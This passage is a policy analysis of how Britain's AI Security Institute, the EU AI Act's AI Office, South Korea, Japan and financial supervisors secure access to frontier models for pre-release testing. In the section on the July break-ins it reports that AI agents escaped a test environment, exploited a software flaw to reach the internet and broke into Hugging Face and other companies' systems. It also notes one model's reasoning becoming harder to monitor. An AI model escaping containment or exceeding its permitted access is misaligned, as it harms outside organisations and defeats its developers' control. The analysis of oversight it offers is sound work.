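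The reversal has at least two other possible explanations. American testers may have finished with the models, in which case the White House gave up very little. The administration may also have become less hostile to safety work in general. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) calls the reversal a sign of a softer stance and notes that Trump's new AI task force had told developers on 9 October to report security incidents. There is not enough public evidence to choose between these explanations. The difference matters to other allies because they could copy British lobbying but could do little to change the administration's general attitude to safety work.

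According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", and he did not claim that the access was permanent.

### Whether AISI tested the November models

Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the September request had ended, because Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's next release is better evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, or safety report, for the models Anthropic released on 9 November. The review follows the card's numbering and includes a section called "UK AISI Testing". The review appeared two days after the release, so AISI very probably had access beforehand.

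That section is in the chapter on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), so it does not show that AISI also repeated its cyber tests. It is less clear whether AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later in November.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before public release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, restricted | Yes; it had no general release |
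| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, in a short testing period |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, restricted | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted at first | Yes, by 12 October |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Very probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Unclear |

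### The argument over a testing law

Critics of the voluntary system argue that a developer can withdraw access whenever it likes. Maynard complained in July that AISI had no legal power to make companies hand over their models, and that Britain therefore depended on American goodwill. After the Mythos 5.1 exclusion, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

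Some MPs had other reasons to ask about a law. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) contains her letter, which does not mention Mythos 5.1.

The Labour government had planned to legislate. Soon after it took office in 2024, Kyle told technology companies that an AI bill would cover large language models and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, making it more independent of ministers. By August 2026 the government had still not committed to compulsory testing, according to eWeek. The plans Downing Street published on 1 December include a bill to toughen cyber security rules for essential services, but for model testing they rely on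 asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help.

Narayan argues that Britain already has the pre-release access a law would be meant to secure. He told MPs that Britain had gained it through expertise and that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had gained it through legislation. He did not rule out a law, but wanted to judge any change by whether it would preserve that access. His concern is reasonable, because a company that cooperated only when forced to might do no more than the law required.

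The events of September weakened his argument. AISI was as skilled when it did not get to test Mythos 5.1 as when it tested Mythos 5 in June. American policy, or Anthropic's view of it, had changed, and British expertise could not prevent that. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, went further and called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If he is right, a testing law might not help much either.

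A law would also have to define what developers must submit. eWeek points out that testing a model by itself is different from testing an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Testing the agent is more relevant to cyberattacks. But a developer can change an agent's tools at any time, so Parliament would have to decide which changes require a new test.

Legislation could also be useful because Parliament has struggled to oversee AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complains that the institute took almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting and then offered a date when MPs were away. A statute could require AISI to report to Parliament regularly, even if it placed no duties on developers.

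### Whether a British law could have overcome the American request

Britain could require developers to let AISI test a frontier model before selling it in the country. This might have worked for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had only made a request, so a British law would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a legal reason to refuse it. They could also have delayed their British launches until the Americans had finished. British companies would then have had to wait, while criminals elsewhere could have used the new models against Britain immediately.

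Such a law would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not supplying that model to anyone in Britain, so Parliament had no British sale to attach a condition to. A broader law might demand access to models sold only in America, but Britain would struggle to enforce it against a company that kept the model and the staff responsible for it in the United States.

No British law could have overridden an American order like the one in June. If the Commerce Department had banned Anthropic from sharing a model with foreigners, the company would have broken American law by giving it to AISI. Britain could have fined Anthropic or banned its products, but neither would have given AISI the model. A British law might also have made an American order more likely, because American officials who expected companies to refuse a request could have used export controls from the start.

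A testing law would be most useful when Washington has no objection. It could compel developers like those that refused in 2024 and guarantee AISI a minimum testing period. It could let American testers go first, provided AISI still got its full time before a British launch. Even then, AISI could delay or block a release only in Britain. When Maynard suggested to Narayan that Britain could not stop these models from being released, Narayan agreed and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either.

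### What other countries could copy

Cost is probably not the main obstacle for a large economy. AISI costs about £60 million a year, which is cheap by the standards of national security, though a small country might struggle to justify the expense. CAISI's much smaller budget is a misleading guide for other countries, because developers have a strong reason to work with their home government's institute however little it spends.

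Setting up an institute is not enough to secure early access to models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with similar bodies. According to Narayan, none of them had access comparable to Britain's in July. He had an obvious interest in making Britain look exceptional, but the others have not shown comparable results from testing unreleased models.

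AISI passes what it learns to Britain's security agencies and the NCSC, which can use it to protect critical infrastructure. Australia and Canada also have close links to American intelligence, so they could organise their institutes in a similar way more easily than countries without such links. This should make developers more confident that their secrets are safe, but it does not guarantee access. The White House asked developers to make Britain wait even though it is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

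Britain's early start is the hardest part of its approach to reproduce. In 2023, Sunak was offering developers something new, and no other government was competing for their time. Developers now work with CAISI, AISI and several private evaluators, and they may need to consult Washington before adding another tester. A new institute would have to persuade them without AISI's three years of results and personal contacts.

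Britain's ties to AI companies probably help it get access, but they could also make ministers reluctant to impose a law that the companies dislike. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, now leads Anthropic's international affairs while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in free use of their models.

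A country starting now would probably do better to specialise than to build a smaller version of AISI. It might offer developers tests in a language their models handle badly, or a simulation of an industrial system that British testers lack. It could also work with AISI, which has an agreement with its Australian counterpart and shares good practice with other institutes, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries as part of his plans for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI can share its methods freely, but it would probably need a developer's permission to share an unreleased model or confidential findings about one.

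A country that copied all of this would still be vulnerable to cyberattacks. In October, Narayan called a breach of Britain's own cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable", LBC reported in *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. By the end of November, Burnham had ordered an investigation into an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to have used AI tools. Narayan has said that the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Other governments could try to do the same without permission from a developer or Washington.

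## The European Union's legal power to inspect models

The European Union already has the kind of law that some British MPs want. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, has allowed the European Commission to demand access to the most advanced AI models and fine developers that refuse, including American companies. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. Legally, the EU can demand far more than AISI gets from its voluntary agreements. But a developer's duties depend on placing a model on the European market, so the law is weakest before a release, when access matters most. By early December, the Commission had not announced any formal demands for access to a model.

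### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and extra ones on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. That threshold is a tenth of the Californian one that Schwab and colleagues used to decide which countries have frontier developers, so the EU's rules also cover some less advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that these developers must address.

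Article 52 of the Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers usually know roughly how much computing power a large training run will use before it starts, so the Commission could hear about a model months before its release. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer never reported, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A model trained with too little computing power to reach the threshold could therefore still fall under the rules if it turned out to be good at hacking.

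The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Commission does not learn from it how well the model attacks networks. Knowing that a model is coming is still useful, and Britain has no legal right to be told even that much.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can start by using Article 91 to request the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state a purpose and a deadline.

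Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. The second ground is probably more useful for cyber-capable models, because the AI Office does not have to suspect the developer of breaking a rule first. It can ask for access through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

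The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights, the servers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose limits that would seriously obstruct the evaluation. This amounts to the white-box access that Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest, and probably includes a version of the model with reduced safeguards. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do.

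The Commission may appoint outside experts to inspect models. A developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one, which is a big improvement on the contracts that private evaluators sign with OpenAI. Finding experts may be difficult, however, because the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both agreed to work with OpenAI in November, so they might struggle to qualify, and few other organisations have their experience.

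If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them.

The July regulation lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. Before opening formal proceedings, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest thing any non-frontier government has to a veto over a release, but it only applies in Europe.

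### What a refusal could cost

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only if turnover is below €500 million.

The same maximum fine applies to a developer that refuses access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for refusing access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would be €200 million in this example. But Article 101 lists refusing access alongside the other infringements and sets no lower maximum for it.

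The Commission would probably fine a first offender less than the maximum. It has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and whether the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Fining a developer is therefore a slow way to get access to its model. If a developer refused access, the Commission might still be arguing about the penalty by the time several rivals had matched the model's cyber abilities. A big developer probably worries more about losing European sales than about the fine.

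### What the Code of Practice requires before release

Most leading developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta is the best-known company that has not, according to Christoph. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and expect more detailed information from developers that have not signed.

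Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must assess the model's systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable and write a report for the AI Office. In many cases the Code also calls for tests by independent outsiders, who often do not get the 20 business days it provides for. The AI Office receives the developer's own account of the risks, but these rules do not require the developer to give it the model before release, and it does not approve the release.

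That account may leave out a lot. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the Code lets developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a company can comply while disclosing little. Her best example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, because it considered the model well enough aligned. The decision may have been right, but the company made it by its own standards. Lena wants the AI Office to list the points at which developers make such judgements and require them to explain each one. This would make the reports easier to compare, though the AI Office would still be reading about models instead of testing them.

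### Whether the law gives access before release

The wording of the EU AI Act makes it doubtful that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also concludes that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market.

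The duty to notify can begin while a model is still in training. The Commission could argue that early notification would be pointless if the AI Office then had to wait for the release before checking anything. It could also ask for early access informally and make clear that it will remember a refusal. But a developer that wanted to resist would have the stronger argument. The AI Office can probably learn of a model before its release, but it cannot force the developer to hand over the model until it reaches the European market.

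Much therefore depends on what counts as placing a model on the EU market. A general release in the EU clearly counts. A restricted release to a few European organisations probably does too, because the Act's definition covers any commercial supply for use in the EU, paid or free, even if the public cannot buy the model. If Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to Euroclear and Swift in June, as the Financial Times' source claimed, it probably placed the model on the EU market, even if they paid nothing. Supplying it only to ENISA for testing would be harder to describe as commercial.

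| Where the developer supplies the model | Can the Commission demand access? | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To the public in the EU | Yes | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| To a few European companies | Probably | Mythos Preview, if the June reports are right |
| Only outside Europe | No, unless the same model is on sale in Europe in another form | Mythos 5.1 in September |
| Nowhere, because only its own staff use it | No, though the Commission claims an exception if the model escapes and affects the EU market | Any new model that Anthropic holds back during its pause |

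This gives developers an incentive to leave Europeans out of early-access programmes, because including a few European banks may bring a model under the Act. There is no sign that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Europe for this reason, and it also left out Britain, which has no such law.

The Commission could have used the Act to evaluate something close to Mythos 5.1 without showing that Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Europe. Fable 5.1, which was available to the public, used the same underlying model, so the Commission could have demanded access to Fable 5.1 and insisted that Anthropic remove any filters that obstructed the evaluation. Anthropic might have challenged this in court, and the US government might have blocked it with an export order like the one in June. But the legal argument seems reasonable, and the same approach could work with any developer that sells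 a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to chosen partners.

A model used only inside a company is much harder for the Commission to inspect. A whistleblower might report dangerous internal use through the Commission's confidential tool for people who work with AI developers, but the report would not give the Commission access to the model.

### How ENISA got Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

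The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for access to Anthropic's model and about a week for access to OpenAI's. The difference shows that little of its access came directly from the law.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, asking for ENISA to get access. Negotiations began late that month, when Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access after EU lobbying, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Anthropic had made an offer by early June, but they had yet to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

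They then argued for months about what ENISA could do with it. The American export order and the slow return of Mythos 5 to foreign users also caused delays. The Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access to it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. AISI, by contrast, had tested Astra before its public release.

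The evidence that the AI Act did much to secure ENISA's access is fairly weak. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission could compel anyone, and agencies in Canada and South Korea joined Project Glasswing in June without the support of a comparable law. The Commission thanked Anthropic for "constructive collaboration" and has not mentioned making a formal demand under Article 92, which would have to state its legal basis and the possible fines. The Next Web describes the access as one of the first clear examples of the Act at work, but acknowledges that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement with Anthropic.

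ENISA's access to Mythos also differs in purpose from the access Article 92 provides. Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos only for defence. Article 92 gives the Commission the right to check compliance and investigate risks, so ENISA could not have used it to demand a tool for finding flaws in European networks. If the EU wants defensive access to a future model, it will have to negotiate again.

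Besides the law, a simpler explanation for OpenAI's speed is that it had brought EU institutions, including ENISA, into its Trusted Access scheme by June. By September, it had presumably settled many of the questions about security and permitted use that delayed Anthropic.

The Act may still have helped indirectly. In June, Virkkunen reminded the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary. Anthropic's negotiators would have known this, and ENISA got the model within about six weeks of the powers taking effect. A company that expects a regulator to be able to demand its model has a good reason to agree to friendlier terms first. This could explain why the talks ended when they did, but so could the end of the American restrictions. The size of the European market probably helped too.

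The next agreement should be quicker if the EU can settle security arrangements in advance. The Commission and ENISA are working on a standard plan for access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which they are developing with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service. The platform may help the EU get early access more than another legal power would, since security was one of the main things the two sides had to settle in June.

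### The first information requests

The AI Office prefers to talk to developers before using its powers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission document, calls technical discussions the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal demands for cases where those discussions fail. By August, the AI Office had been holding such discussions for a year.

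The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the first set. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that, according to Virkkunen, some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

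With these requests, the EU can demand more from developers than most governments can. They could help it judge a developer's security and testing, but they do not give it the model or a release date.

### The inquiry into the July break-ins

The AI Office's first serious dispute concerns AI agents that attacked outside organisations during tests. In July, two of OpenAI's models, including its flagship Sol, escaped from a test environment. The Next Web reported that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

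OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is perhaps the best example so far of European rules leading companies to share information early. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to reporting serious incidents, and the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. But officials did not say how much notice they had received, and the companies may have warned other governments too.

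They also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Bloomberg dates the requests about the break-ins to October, but the topics Virkkunen listed in a speech that month closely match those of the August requests. The AI Office may have followed up on its earlier questions, or some reports may have treated the two sets of requests as one.

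On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after the break-ins, the Commission had not decided whether to open a case. An inquiry this slow could lead to a company being punished for poor containment, but it would not help anyone prepare for a new model.

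### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has jurisdiction over the break-ins, because they happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the main arguments from a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent's escape meant its developer had put it into service.

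An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Stanciuc also reports that people familiar with the matter argue the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

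Scannell's reading fits the text better. The Act applies to models that a company has supplied commercially, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by letting an agent break in. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for changing the law, but it does not identify an existing rule that OpenAI broke. The second argument has a similar problem, since the duty to assess risks applies only to providers of models that the Act covers.

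The Commission might have a stronger case over Sol. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July. If the break-in happened after that and involved the same model, OpenAI could not easily claim that Sol was a research model not yet on the market. It would have to rely on its staff's use of Sol for research at the time. The Commission could not make this argument about the second model if OpenAI had not yet released it.

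If the Commission wins, these two companies and other developers will have to consider European rules while testing models that Europeans cannot yet use. If it loses, the AI Office will have little say over this testing stage, when AISI and the American government do their most useful work.

Settling the case might be more valuable to the EU than a fine. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, OpenAI could promise to let the AI Office test future models before release if the Commission drops the case. A developer might accept this to avoid a long case. But it is unclear whether early testing would count as reducing risk under this article.

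### Staffing and American pressure

The AI Office may not have enough people to use all these powers. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff in June, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Next Web puts the team that began enforcement at 36, probably because it counts a slightly different group. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

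Forty people could evaluate one or two models in depth if they had time to prepare, but they would struggle to test every major release while also reading developers' reports and investigating incidents. Even AISI ran short of time with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it would compete with developers for them.

American opposition is another reason for the Commission to be cautious. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* warns that formal investigations could increase tensions. The EU has also postponed parts of the AI Act that deal with high-risk uses of AI, but an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that this did not affect the powers over general-purpose models.

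### Hungary's plan to put EU teams inside developers

To close the gap before release, Hungary circulated a paper in October calling for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who would be involved while developers build and test their models. The team would assess risks and could slow or stop development of any model it considered dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Hungary also wants vetted, security-cleared evaluators and a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, as Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports.

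Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the plan at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He compared it to the ideas of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just called for independent experts to be involved during development and testing. Tanács argued that voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives.

Other countries support parts of this. Finland and Estonia have called for the EU to have its own capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and a plan for responding to serious incidents. At the December meeting, ministers from France and Estonia also spoke in favour of international work on AI safety, but UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* does not report that either endorsed putting EU teams inside developers.

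The proposal addresses the right stage, and security-cleared staff would answer one of the developers' most reasonable objections. But the current AI Act does not seem to allow the proposal, because it would give the EU power over models that are not yet on its market. The EU would have to change the law or persuade developers to agree. The power to stop development is the least realistic part. Most of this development happens in the United States, where the EU could not enforce an order to halt a training run. It could only threaten the company's European sales, and the US government might forbid the company to give foreign officials any access to the model.

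A developer might accept a more modest version, in which a few EU evaluators could examine a model and warn European cyber agencies but could not stop its development. OpenAI has already agreed to let private evaluators examine models during training. The EU could offer to accept the evaluators' findings as evidence that the developer complies with the AI Act, which would save the company work later. The EU would also have to find the evaluators, and the AI Office could not spare many of its own.

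## Regulation by smaller markets and by sector supervisors

The EU's legal powers influence developers because they want to sell in its very large market. Other non-frontier countries have smaller markets and, so far, weaker laws. South Korea and Japan have passed general AI laws, but neither law can compel a developer to hand over a model before release. Many governments have more power over the banks and utilities that use AI than over AI developers, and can learn about models through them, though usually only once a model is in use.

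### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The best evidence on these countries' rules is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. It covers Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, the EU, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Britain. The researchers tried to include every major region but were limited by the languages they could read. The sample is not random, so the study's percentages do not describe the world.

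In June and July, the researchers collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. They extracted 382 provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who has the duty, whether it is binding and the consequences of ignoring it. They left out defence and national security, so an intelligence agency's power to inspect models would not appear in their data.

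Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding law in force, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those.

| What the jurisdiction has | How many of the twenty |
|---|---|
| Any binding provision of its own in force | 10, or 11 counting the rules of Dubai's financial free zone |
| A binding duty on model developers to assess risks | 2: the EU and South Korea |
| A public body that evaluates models | 11 |
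| An evaluation body that can act on what it finds | 1: the EU |
| A duty to report serious incidents with both a deadline and a consequence | 2: the EU, and Brazil for AI used in its courts |

Britain has twelve binding provisions, but they come from laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to the developer of a general-purpose model. No jurisdiction prohibits offensive cyber capabilities in a model. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with tougher duties for developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

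The study is inconsistent about Korea. According to its summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding rule that requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of the Korean law as one. Either way, any such duty falls on the company and does not give Korean officials a model to test.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the law's safety duties apply only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious harm to people's fundamental rights. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally be subject to the EU's strictest rules but not to Korea's safety duties.

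When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model met the conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That may change, because the government was consulting in the summer on more detailed rules for the most powerful models.

A company that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce its model's risks, set up a system for managing them, and submit the results to the science minister. This duty comes from Article 32(2), according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). Foreign companies must appoint a local representative, who submits the results for them, if they have global revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($681 million), Korean sales of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google both fell under this requirement in January, according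 to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

The minister therefore receives a company's own account of its risks. The law firm Shin & Kim says the minister can open an investigation after a complaint or a suspected breach. But a developer that has not yet released a model in Korea has probably not breached anything. The wording of the law may also help developers. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports the lawyer Kang Ji-won's warning that the law covers companies that "provide" AI. A bank that built its own system to assess loans could argue that it provides only loans. A developer could make a similar argument about a model that only its own staff use.

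The penalties are very small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, and the government can impose it only on a company that has ignored an order to correct a problem. For a company with annual global revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue. The government has also promised at least a year without fines, and The Korea Herald reported that the government might extend this period.

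South Korea's law may change. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains that the science ministry narrowed the law's scope through detailed rules instead of asking parliament to amend it, and that a presidential council has since called for amendments. The amendments could include a power to test models, but the government has mostly moved towards lighter regulation. The country's cyber agency, KISA, got access to Mythos Preview in June by joining Anthropic's programme, when no model was known to fall under the law's safety duties.

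### Japan's AI law

Japan's 2025 law covers developers at an earlier stage than Korea's but has even less force. Article 7 requires any business that "intends to develop or provide" products or services that use AI to cooperate with the government's AI measures. This could include an American company with an unreleased model. Article 25 allows a headquarters chaired by the prime minister to ask private companies for help when it finds this particularly necessary. But Japanese Law Translation's English text of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) contains no penalty for refusing and no power to inspect a model.

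Under Article 16, the government can investigate misuse and then give companies guidance and advice. It may also publicly name a company that breaks its obligations, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The approach is deliberately light, and the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* says the aim is to make Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI.

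Guidance from Japanese ministries can have more effect than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which did not name its target because everyone knew who it was. Such guidance works best on companies that deal with the ministry regularly and will need its goodwill. OpenAI might well agree to a Japanese request for an early test, since it has customers in Japan. It would be much less likely to agree if the White House had asked it to wait.

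### How supervisors can reach a developer through its customers

A financial supervisor can penalise a bank or withdraw its licence, a kind of power that most AI institutes lack. It can tell the bank which tests and contract terms to require from suppliers, including AI developers. A developer may never deal with the supervisor directly, but it has to accept the terms if it wants to sell to banks in that country.

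Schwab and colleagues found five documents of this kind for financial services, from Britain, India, Israel, South Korea and the UAE. None is a statute, but the financial sector has 15 of the 55 provisions that the researchers classed as enforceable guidance, meaning advice from a body that can act against those who ignore it.

The EU has gone further and put its financial rules into binding law. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. A bank that pays to use a model through a developer's servers is normally buying a technology service covered by the law. DORA gives supervisors several ways to find out about such a service:

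- Firms must report major technology incidents to their supervisor. The first report is due within four hours of the firm classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after it noticed the incident.
- The most important firms must have experts attack their live systems at least every three years, imitating real attackers.
- Contracts for services that support critical functions must give the firm and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The firm also needs a plan for leaving that supplier.
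- EU authorities can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and supervise it directly. A designated supplier that withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using a critical supplier's service until it deals with a risk. The threat is credible because the supplier would lose many customers at once. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. EU officials can inspect a critical supplier's premises in America only if the supplier agrees and the American authorities do not object, so the home government can block this route too.

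DORA is more useful for finding problems with a service that banks already use than for getting early access to a new one. Its incident reports would also leave out some of the most useful information about cyber-capable models. If Euroclear used Mythos Preview and found a serious flaw that nobody had exploited, it would have no incident to report. Firms may report such threats voluntarily, and a supervisor can demand documents it considers relevant, but it must know what to ask for. A supervisor that wants early warning should therefore tell firms with access to restricted models to report serious flaws without waiting for an attack.

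The exit plans may be just as valuable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that when the US government suspended foreign access to Fable 5 in June, businesses using it through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time. Buying an American model through a European cloud contract would not have protected a bank, but a plan for switching to another model at short notice would have helped. DORA already requires such a plan if the service supports a critical function.

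The UAE gets some of the same results without a statute. In 2026 guidance, its central bank told financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the guidance works like binding law, because an institution that ignores it could lose its licence. But an annual review is too infrequent for models that can lose their lead within weeks, and it only covers suppliers the institution already uses.

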